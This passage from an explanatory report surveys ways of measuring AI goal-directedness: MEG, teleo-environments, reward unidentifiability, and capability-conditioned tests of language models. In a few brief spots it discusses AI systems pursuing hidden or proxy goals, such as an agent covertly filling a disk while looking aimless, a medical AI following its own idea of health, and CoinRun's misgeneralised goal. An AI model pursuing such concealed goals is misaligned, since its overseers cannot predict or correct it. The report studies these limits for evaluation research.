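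To distinguish the two systems, we have to change what their actions lead to. Suppose that after ten trials we replace the heater with an air conditioner and cross the mouse's passages so that the left one leads to the right-hand side. The thermostat keeps behaving as before, but we assume for simplicity that the mouse adjusts immediately.

| Record | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
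|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, 10 ordinary trials | 1/36 | 1/11 | 0.77 |
| Thermostat, 10 more trials after the change | 1/121 | 1/3,879,876 | 0.00003 |
| Mouse, 10 more trials after the change | 1/7,683,984 | 1/21 | Over 0.9999 |

The comparison now separates them very clearly, but only because someone interfered as well as applying the formula. Perry's account of purpose and the later definition by Kenton and colleagues both imply a similar approach.

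### How much better than chance?

MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of choosing between calling it an agent and calling it a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. This requires a model of how something with that goal would behave, but no list of devices.

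A model on which the system always takes the best action is too strict, because a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore considered every attainable level of expected utility. For each level, they took the most random policy that reaches it, which is the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a choice with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If all we suppose about a mouse is that it gets the cheese four times out of five, we have no reason to assume that its mistakes follow a pattern.

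For a single decision, these policies all have the same form. The probability of action d in situation s is

π(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

Here U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action, the sum runs over all available actions d′, and β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. When β is negative, the worst action is the most likely.

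Take a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, and a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A model mouse with parameter β goes to the cheese with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

We measure how well a model predicts the real mouse by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which comes to 0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p). A perfect prediction would score 0.

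| β | p | Score as a prediction of the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.8 | −0.50 |
| 1.47 | 0.95 | −0.64 |
| 2.30 | 0.99 | −0.93 |

The best model has β = ln 2, or about 0.69, and goes to the cheese exactly as often as the mouse does. A model that is nearly always right does worse than a coin toss, because it treats the mouse's mistakes as almost impossible. Subtracting the coin toss's score from the best one gives the mouse's MEG:

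−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

In general, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/n))]

where E is the average over what the system actually does, D is the action it takes, n is the number of actions available and the sum runs over its decisions.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of ln 2, or about 0.69. The best model of it has an infinite β and predicts every move with certainty, so it scores 0, which is ln 2 above the score for chance. Each trial therefore doubles the odds that the mouse is after the cheese rather than moving at random. With a MEG of 0.19, the odds typically grow by a factor of about 1.2 per trial, or about 47 over twenty trials.

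We can also score the two rats in the T-shaped maze from the start of this report. Rat A, which follows the lamp to the food nine times out of ten, has a MEG of 0.37 for finding food. Rat B, which always turns left, has a MEG of 0 for finding food but 0.69 for being in the left arm.

A perfect thermostat with two equally likely temperatures and two actions has a MEG of 0.69 for keeping the room at its setting, the same as the perfect mouse. The calculation does not depend on how simple the thermostat's mechanism is. This differs from Dennett's test, which was whether the intentional stance does better than the alternatives, not just better than guessing. But if the thermostat spends half its time wired to an air conditioner, its action is right only half the time and its MEG over the whole period is 0, while the mouse that adjusts immediately stays at 0.69.

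The raindrop's score depends on how we model it, because MEG does not itself determine whether an event is a decision. If we model the raindrop as having only one option at each point, its MEG is ln 1 = 0. But if we model a trickle of water as choosing left or right at each fork, and give it utility for reaching lower ground, it always makes the best choice and its MEG is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per fork.

### What the score does and does not depend on

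Doubling every utility doesn't change the mouse's MEG, because the best model then has half the β and makes the same predictions. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change it either. This matters because the size of the numbers in a utility function is usually arbitrary. If we used a simpler method that fixed β at 1 and scored the predictions directly, a perfect mouse would score −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under the doubled ones, even though its behaviour was the same.

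The highest possible MEG depends on the number of decisions, because it is the sum of ln n over all of them. A perfect thermostat that switches 100 times can score 69, while a perfect mouse that chooses once can score only 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence, and more decisions can provide more evidence, so the thermostat's higher score does not mean that it is a hundred times as determined as the mouse.

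MEG is always 0 for an outcome that the system can't influence. Someone who shouts at a televised football match has no effect on the result, so every way of shouting has the same expected utility, and the model can't predict the shouting better than chance. A score of 0 seems right if MEG is meant to measure the person's effect on the result, but less so if it is meant to measure what they want, since they may badly want one team to win. Rajcic and Søgaard use the related case of a mouse in a grid without cheese to object to MEG.

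A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG as one that always goes to it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They also mention that MEG can easily be made negative whenever the system does worse than chance. This change, or at least a check of the sign of β, is needed to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or working against it.

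The observer often doesn't know which utility function to test, but can calculate MEG for a family of them and take the highest value. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: the mouse prefers having the cheese, prefers not having it, or is indifferent.

The outcome that matters may also lie far in the future. Suppose a mouse's moves today affect next week's meals only by changing where it is tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues proved that its MEG for tomorrow's position is at least as high as its MEG for next week's meals, if we use the best-fitting utility function for each. We therefore don't have to wait a week for evidence that the mouse is pursuing something, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it wants to be in that position as an end in itself.

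### Results on a windy cliff

When one decision affects the next, an algorithm has to search for the best β. It raises β if the real system gets more utility than the model and lowers β if the real system gets less. For the mouse that gets the cheese with probability 0.8, the search stops when the model's average utility is 0.6, the same as the mouse's.

MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, the wind pushes the agent up an extra square. Each step brings a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

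They first tested agents that took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. In the table, "known utility" is MEG for the actual rewards. "Unknown utility" is the highest MEG found among the utility functions over the squares that a small neural network could represent.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
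| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the agent becomes more random, as they should. The known-utility score is already surprisingly low at ε = 0.1, given that an optimal agent scored 37.8. This is probably because MEG's model agents make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas these agents were just as likely to make either. Allowing for steps towards the cliff requires a lower β, which makes the model predict the good moves less well. If this is right, MEG partly measures whether a system's mistakes fit the pattern assumed in the model. The agents in *Agents and Devices* would have fitted these records better, because they make mistakes at a constant rate ε.

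In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal over more squares, and tested an optimal agent each time.

| Length of the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal region is larger, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for that region. This is why the known-utility score mostly fell, though it rose slightly at the end. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares described its behaviour better than the real utility function did.

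In the first row, the search over many utility functions produced a lower score than the actual rewards did. If the network could represent those rewards, a perfect search would have scored at least 37.8. The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

### Limits of MEG

The choice of variables can make MEG meaningless. If we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every system that acts by a fixed rule gets the highest possible score, since we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's MEG for the text it produces would not be very informative. The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that the system's goal is about. An agent that is carefully filling up a disk may look aimless to an observer who records only which web pages it opens.

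MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. The CoinRun agent would presumably have scored well for reaching the coin on its training levels and much worse once the coin moved. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG in deliberately altered environments as well, which might separate real goals from things that merely accompanied them in training.

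Finally, a record of past behaviour is not enough, because an observer has to be able to run other policies in the environment to find out how much utility they would earn. In a large environment this calculation may take too long to be practical. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that needs less computation. They compared two ways of generating a policy, which were solving for a good policy under a random reward function and picking a policy at random, and asked how much more likely the first was to produce a given policy. Because nobody can count all the policies, they trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If the classifier estimates a probability p that the policy came from the first source, the measure is p / (1 − p).

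They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever chose an action that left it in the same state. Policies that came from reward functions did so less often. Relying on that clue could mislead us about a system whose goal is to keep things as they are, like a thermostat in a room that is already warm enough.

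### Can we read a goal into anything?

Despite these measures, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, still found no established method for reliably attributing goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to work towards precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that could be used to measure AI systems. One group of researchers has studied which attributions are possible at all.

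In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) asked whether we can consistently read beliefs and a goal into a machine's internal states, rather than which description predicts the machine best. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone must act without seeing the full state of the world.) An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state. When the machine receives an input, its new state must stand for the belief Bayes' rule would produce, and its action must be the best one given that belief and the goal.

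Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose state is a single number between 0 and 1, which we can read as its probability that a hidden variable has the value 1. It takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. The beliefs may be false, as long as they change in the right way. For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is the machine together with such an interpretation. This requires much more knowledge than Dennett's stance, since the observer has to know how the machine works inside.

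McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, went back to using behaviour alone. They defined a teleo-environment as an imagined world together with a signal for success. We may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other policy would have a better chance than the system's own of succeeding at least once in that world. The system's actual environment need not resemble the imagined world, because the teleo-environment represents the beliefs as well as the goals we attribute to the system.

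They proved that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, such as one that places the system in a world where success is certain whatever happens. More surprisingly, any system that acts by a fixed rule has a teleo-environment in which its behaviour is the only best policy. To construct one, we suppose the system believes that it cannot succeed if it departs at all from what it actually does, so a clock would be interpreted as believing that its success depends on its next tick.

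A random policy can't be the only best one in this way, because at least one fixed policy would do just as well. This changes if memory is limited. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never turns off, she misses both. If she turns off with probability p each time, her chance of success is (1 − p) × p, which reaches its maximum of one in four at p = 0.5. An observer who concluded from her randomness that she had no goal would be wrong.

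McGregor and colleagues describe their result about fixed rules as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If being an agent only means being optimal for some goal and some beliefs, agents have no distinctive behaviour for a test to detect. They mention *Agents and Devices* as an approach that must meet this challenge. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question more bluntly whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in this way even in principle.

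One reasonable reply is that Orseau and colleagues limited which goals they considered. Their experiment used four balloons as the possible goals, and in the general theory they could give less weight to goals with longer descriptions. The clock's supposed fear of missing a tick takes as long to describe as the ticking itself. MEG can avoid the problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. But the theorem shows that the results of these tests depend heavily on such restrictions, so observers need to state and defend them. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to judge which attributions are better, and that this leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea.

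Their work also shows how easily an observer can confuse an agent's goals with its beliefs. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. With probability 0.9 it has already succeeded and is in room X, and otherwise it has failed and is in room Y, but it can't tell which. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The best choice is B, because the agent has nothing left to gain in X. An observer who sees it choose B might conclude that it thinks it is in Y, although X is more likely.

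*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to regulators, things that keep a state within limits. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that nothing can regulate a system well unless it is itself a model of what it regulates. Virgo and colleagues proved a different version, in which an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates as signals arrive. With a thermostat, the observer first chooses a set of good combined states of thermostat and room, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C, and then finds a subset that the two never leave once they are in it. When the thermostat is in a particular state, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is in one of the conditions that go with that state in the subset.

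A doorstop also passes. It has only one state, so its "belief" that all is well never changes, whatever the door does. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs narrow as clues come in. They have not yet worked out how to measure the difference, which we would need to do to say where a thermostat lies between the two.

*Agents and Devices* made the answer depend on the observer's weights, and here it depends on the observer's choice of a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that it depends on other choices too. The paper takes agency to require a boundary, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends on how we choose to measure each one. For example, its goal comes from inside the system only if we draw the boundary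 to include the person who sets the dial.

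## Can behaviour settle which goal a system has?

Like the raindrop and the rat that always turns left, everything fits some utility function perfectly. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which fits a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour, even a whole life, fits a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Saying that a system maximises its utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless we restrict which utility functions count.

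One remedy that MacDermott and colleagues mention is to give less weight to complicated utility functions. This would favour "it wants food", which is short, over a utility function that has to list all of the twitching creature's twitches. The remedy seems sensible, but it relies on the assumption that the system is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, even a very simple goal is hard to identify.

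### Three readings of one rat

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about a person's wants without knowing how rational the person is. They split the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R scores each act in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer who knows the policy π is looking for a pair such that

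p(R) = π

Suppose a maze has food on the left and water on the right. A rat goes to the food whenever it is hungry and to the water whenever it is thirsty. At least three pairs fit:

| Reading | Rewards when hungry | Rewards when thirsty | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Food 1, water 0 | Food 0, water 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | Food −1, water 0 | Food 0, water −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
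| Indifferent | Both 0 | Both 0 | Food when hungry, water when thirsty, whatever the rewards |

The anti-rational rat hates food when it is hungry, but is so bad at getting what it wants that it eats every time. This description predicts every move correctly, absurd as it sounds. Any reward function will fit the rat's behaviour if we can pair it with any planner. We could say that the rat cares only about the company of other rats, and that its planner responds to this desire by sending it to the food or the water.

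Watching the rat for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly. Making the food unpleasant, which worked well on lever-pressing rats, doesn't help either. On the rational reading, the reward for food drops from 1 to, say, −1, and the hungry rat goes to the water. On the anti-rational reading, the reward for food rises from −1 to 1, and the rat also goes to the water because it still picks the lowest reward.

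The difference matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a helper can either open the door to the food or shut it, and the right choice is worth 1 to the rat and the wrong one −1. A wrong choice therefore leaves the rat 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

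### Why the simplest reading need not be the right one

Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward function gives little reason to reject the indifferent reading. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent reading adds only that all rewards are zero, so it is hardly more complex than the policy and about as simple as any reading can be.

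Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes 10,000 bits, and the indifferent reading needs 50 more bits of instructions (both figures are invented). That reading then takes at most 10,050 bits. A reading that a psychologist would accept has to specify what the person wants and where they go wrong. It can't take much less than 10,000 bits and may well take more. Reversing the psychologist's reading, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and always plans against those wants, adds only two minus signs.

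Armstrong and Mindermann proved these points for any programming language in which such basic operations are short. They argued, but did not prove, that the psychologist's reading is more complex than the indifferent one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include its strength for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and can change their minds in response to arguments. Some of the information in the psychologist's reading therefore comes from the psychologist, not the behaviour.

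One might object that this argument proves too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and nobody concludes that physics is hopeless because someone could put everything into the "laws" and leave the starting conditions empty. The shortest program for the rat's policy might also contain something like "find the food", because that is shorter than a list of turns. The indifferent reading would then contain this program, and we could identify the rat's goal from how the program worked. This is a good reply to the indifferent reading, although it relies on the program's structure as well as its length. It doesn't help with the anti-rational reading, because a program that searches for the highest score is no simpler than one that searches for the lowest.

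Yet people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. One of them is that creatures usually do what is good by their own standards. Dennett built something like this into the intentional stance by starting from what a system ought to want. MEG leaves it out, and gives a mouse that always avoids cheese the same score as one that always finds it.

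The assumption can also mislead. An observer who applies it strictly will conclude that someone who keeps missing deadlines wants to miss them. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't solve this, since a bias produces the same mistake repeatedly.

### What an experimenter can learn by choosing the maze

If we do assume that the system is rational, well-chosen experiments can reveal a great deal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that always acts in the best way for its reward function, and an observer who can watch it in several environments. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour.)

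They distinguished two reasons why the observer might be unable to identify the reward function. The first is harmless. Rewards can be expressed in different units, so values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same choices as values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second is that different goals may produce the same behaviour in one environment, even if they would produce different behaviour in another.

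In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen its route. With the walls in different places, its route shows that it does value y. In another arrangement, it goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, and the agent stays wherever it ends up, then choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 implies that y is worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

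Amin and Singh also showed how quickly an experimenter with complete control of the environment could find every value. With 16 places, for example, the experimenter pairs them off and in each place lets the agent either stay or move to the other place in the pair. A single experiment can include all eight pairs, so four experiments identify the best place and another four the worst. The experimenter scores the best place as 1 and the worst as 0.

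In every other place, the agent can then stay or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the best place or the worst. Here is how the experimenter would close in on a place whose true value is 0.3:

| Chance of the best place | Agent's choice | Value must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gamble | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Gamble | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Gamble | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

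Seven such steps narrow the range to less than 0.01, and the experimenter can test all the places at once. That makes 15 experiments in total. In general, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of places and ε is the error the experimenter will accept.

Real experimenters can seldom arrange such gambles, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried still got the value of some square wrong by more than 5. When they chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. With random mazes, the largest error was about 0.97 at best.

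This is a systematic version of what experimenters did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. But it cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent, since an indifferent agent could behave in any way, including the way observed. It also cannot rule out an anti-rational agent, which Amin and Singh excluded only by assuming optimal behaviour. Arghal and colleagues add that the method requires the agent to see everything relevant and to cope perfectly with each new environment, which is unlikely for language model agents. Such an agent may go the wrong way in an unfamiliar maze because it is lost, even if its goal is to reach the exit.

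### When the system's beliefs are uncertain

Even if we know what a system wants, we may not know what it will do, because that also depends on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much past behaviour can narrow the possibilities. They assumed that an AI system chooses whatever is best according to its own model of the world, and that this model is right about what each choice leads to in the environment the observer has seen, but may be wrong elsewhere.

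Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants patients to recover. Blood pressure, which is either at level 0 or at level 1, also affects recovery. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues constructed two models of the world that agree completely about the original patients but not about the new ones:

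| | Recovery, original patients | New patients, first model | New patients, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one with the second model would choose treatment 0. The original data don't show which model the AI has. An observer who saw the AI choose treatment 0 might wrongly conclude that it no longer wanted patients to recover.

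The data still limit what the AI can believe. Two in five of the original patients had blood pressure at level 1 anyway. Among them, treatment 1 cured all and treatment 0 cured half, a lead of 0.2 as a share of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other three in five would do at level 1. At one extreme, only treatment 0 would cure them, and at the other, only treatment 1 would. So the AI's estimate of how much better treatment 1 is must lie between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes zero, so we can't rule out either treatment.

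We could predict the AI's choice if the old and new situations overlapped more. If nine in ten of the original patients had been at level 1, with the same cure rates, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and the AI would certainly choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues then loosened their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly off, with a total error in its probabilities of up to 0.1, the range widens to −0.55 to 0.88. They also considered an AI that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measure its developers intended. If that idea agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when the measure shows a healthy patient, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If there is no known connection between the two, the range is −1 to 1, so the observer has learned nothing. The range is also −1 to 1 if the AI learns that something about the patients has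 changed but not how.

Bellot and colleagues proved that, even in the original environment, an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that an AI system believes it is treating someone unfairly. Here "unfairly" means that the person would have fared differently as a member of another group.

These limits apply to an observer who has only past behaviour. Seeing the AI act in more environments narrows the possibilities, and a safe trial with the new patients would show directly which treatment it chooses. But developers often need to predict its choice before they can run the trial.

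### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard use several cases to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, so they think more experiments would not be enough to settle which goal a system has.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so they conclude that random wandering is indistinguishable from looking for it. They object that by this standard any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But MEG is 0 here however the mouse behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed at cheese. This is true only in the sense that no behaviour provides any evidence that the mouse is looking for cheese.

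A better version of the objection is that when there is no cheese, a mouse searching every corner gets the same score as one that is asleep. Scheffler's missing keys raised much the same problem for the feedback definition. An experimenter can deal with it by hiding cheese in some trials, where the searching mouse will find more than the sleeping one.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suspect that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise "affecting" an outcome, because its moves lead to different states on the way. But if all those states have the same utility, every move is equally good and MEG is still 0. The score can be positive only if utility depends on something else, such as how long the mouse survives, which is a different goal.

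### How finely to describe a goal

It is harder to tell from behaviour how specific a goal is. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if we separated out the proteins? Does a tennis player want to win, or to win by a certain margin? Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always add another condition to a goal, and that a description with n conditions is difficult to distinguish from one with n + 1.

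We can often test a single condition. If we replace the cheese with another food and the mouse loses interest, it wasn't just hungry. Tinklepaugh's monkeys similarly refused a substitute food. But we can't test every condition. Amin and Singh's method works because the experimenter starts with a fixed list of places, but the question of grain is what should be on that list.

A related difficulty is that a goal may depend on things the system doesn't represent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If we offer it a yellow sponge and it runs to the sponge, the goal "something yellow" predicts its behaviour better than "cheese" does, whatever its history.

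### Two mice and a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard next put two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse may have anticipated this reasoning. The causal diagrams behind MEG do not allow two decisions to depend on each other in this way. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

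This is a serious practical limit, particularly for AI agents that work in teams. But the mice may still have definite goals, just as the weather has a definite state even though it is hard to calculate. Part of the circle also disappears if we follow the mice over time, because each mouse can react only to what the other has already done. The remaining problem is what each believes about the other's beliefs, though in practice people seldom take such reasoning beyond two or three levels.

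Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard looked for goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into groups. They then used another classifier, called a probe, to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The probe did no better than chance. They concluded that goals are not directly encoded in networks, because too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

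Two networks can do exactly the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so the weight in a given position may have a different role in each. Most researchers who use probes read the activations of a single model, which are the values its units take as it processes an input. In a single model, a given position always belongs to the same unit. Arghal and colleagues used this method on one language model and could recover roughly where the model represented itself and its target in a grid.

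The failed probe also doesn't show that there was nothing in the networks to find. Anyone could probably tell the two groups apart by giving each network some points and checking which task it did well. And sorting points is at most a goal in a loose sense, since these networks didn't act on anything.

### Unreal or only imprecise?

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to run AI systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without deciding beforehand what goals the systems have. But to persist is to keep going until something happens, as Tolman's definition made explicit, so the observer still needs some idea of what that something is. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

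Even if every measurement depends on the framework an observer chooses, goals may still be real. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both are facts that anyone can check. Dennett similarly argues that observers choose which goals to consider, but not how well each one predicts a mouse's behaviour.

The rational and anti-rational readings are a little like those two speeds. We can turn one into the other by reversing both the rewards and the planner, and both always give the same prediction of what the rat will do. The difference therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict an AI system, but it does matter to someone who wants to build a machine that gives people what they want, because the two readings imply opposite conclusions about what the machine should do. Armstrong and Mindermann had building such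 a machine in mind, and their result is a much bigger problem for that than for prediction.

Predictions can fail when two goals fit a system's behaviour so far but will lead to different behaviour later, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. In such cases there is usually a fact about what the system would do, even if no one has found it out.

Some systems may have no exact goal. Suppose a language model agent has always refused to delete a folder, and we want to know whether it is protecting the folder or the information in it. We could make a backup and ask it to delete the original. If it agrees every time, it was probably protecting the information. If it agrees or refuses depending on how we phrase the request, neither description is quite right, although "it protects the folder" may still predict most of what it does.

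## What have tests on language model agents found?

Failure at a task is weak evidence that a language model agent isn't pursuing the goal in its instructions, because the agent may be unable to do better. Rat A in the T-shaped maze, for example, might sometimes miss the food because of poor eyesight or a lack of interest, and its MEG score would be the same either way.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness, is

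GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

Here E[R_π] is the system's average score on the task, and E[R_π₀] is the average score from acting at random. The maximum is over all policies π* with the same relevant abilities as the system. A GD of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, 0 means it does only as well as chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance. A value above 1 means the experimenter has misjudged the system's abilities.

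Rat A finds food with probability 0.9, and a coin toss would find it with probability 0.5. Suppose that a separate eyesight test shows how often the rat can tell which lamp is lit:

| Rat A's eyesight | Best it could do | What it does | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the last row, the rat is doing its best. But the eyesight test works only if the rat also tries during it. If it were half asleep, it would seem to have bad eyes, and its later lapses in the maze would look like the best it could do.

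A torpedo with a sluggish rudder can score 1 on GD even if it often misses. So can a thermostat, which always does the one thing it can do. GD therefore doesn't establish that a system has a goal. The experimenter chooses the goal, and the score measures how fully the system uses its abilities towards that goal.

### Building towers from blocks

Everitt and colleagues gave language models text-based tasks with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but the readings varied, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The researchers told the model about this variation and explained that repeated measurements help.

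Repeated measurements make the model much less likely to rank the blocks wrongly. If two blocks are 8 and 9 centimetres tall and the model measures each once, it will rank them wrongly about one time in five. If it averages four measurements of each, the risk falls to about one in twenty, and with sixteen of each it is below one in a thousand.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues used a simulation:

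1. In a separate task, ask the model only for the height of one block, and record how far off its estimates are over many runs.
2. Take a set of real block heights from the tower task and add one of the recorded errors, chosen at random, to each.
3. Assume that the model would stack the two blocks that now look tallest, and note how tall that tower really is.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

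For example, with errors of −0.4, −0.6 and +0.7, the simulated model would estimate blocks of 9, 8 and 7 centimetres at 8.6, 7.4 and 7.7. It would stack the 9 and the 7, making a tower of 16 centimetres when 17 was possible. A model that estimates heights badly therefore has a lower standard to meet.

They treated three harder tasks in the same way:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
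|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and build the towers | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

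Plan and Execute also tests whether a model can cope with interference. The environment replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adds a random passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its replies.

In March and April 2025, the researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Most fell short of a GD of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, the gap was too small to be certain that they fell short at all. All eight models are now well out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

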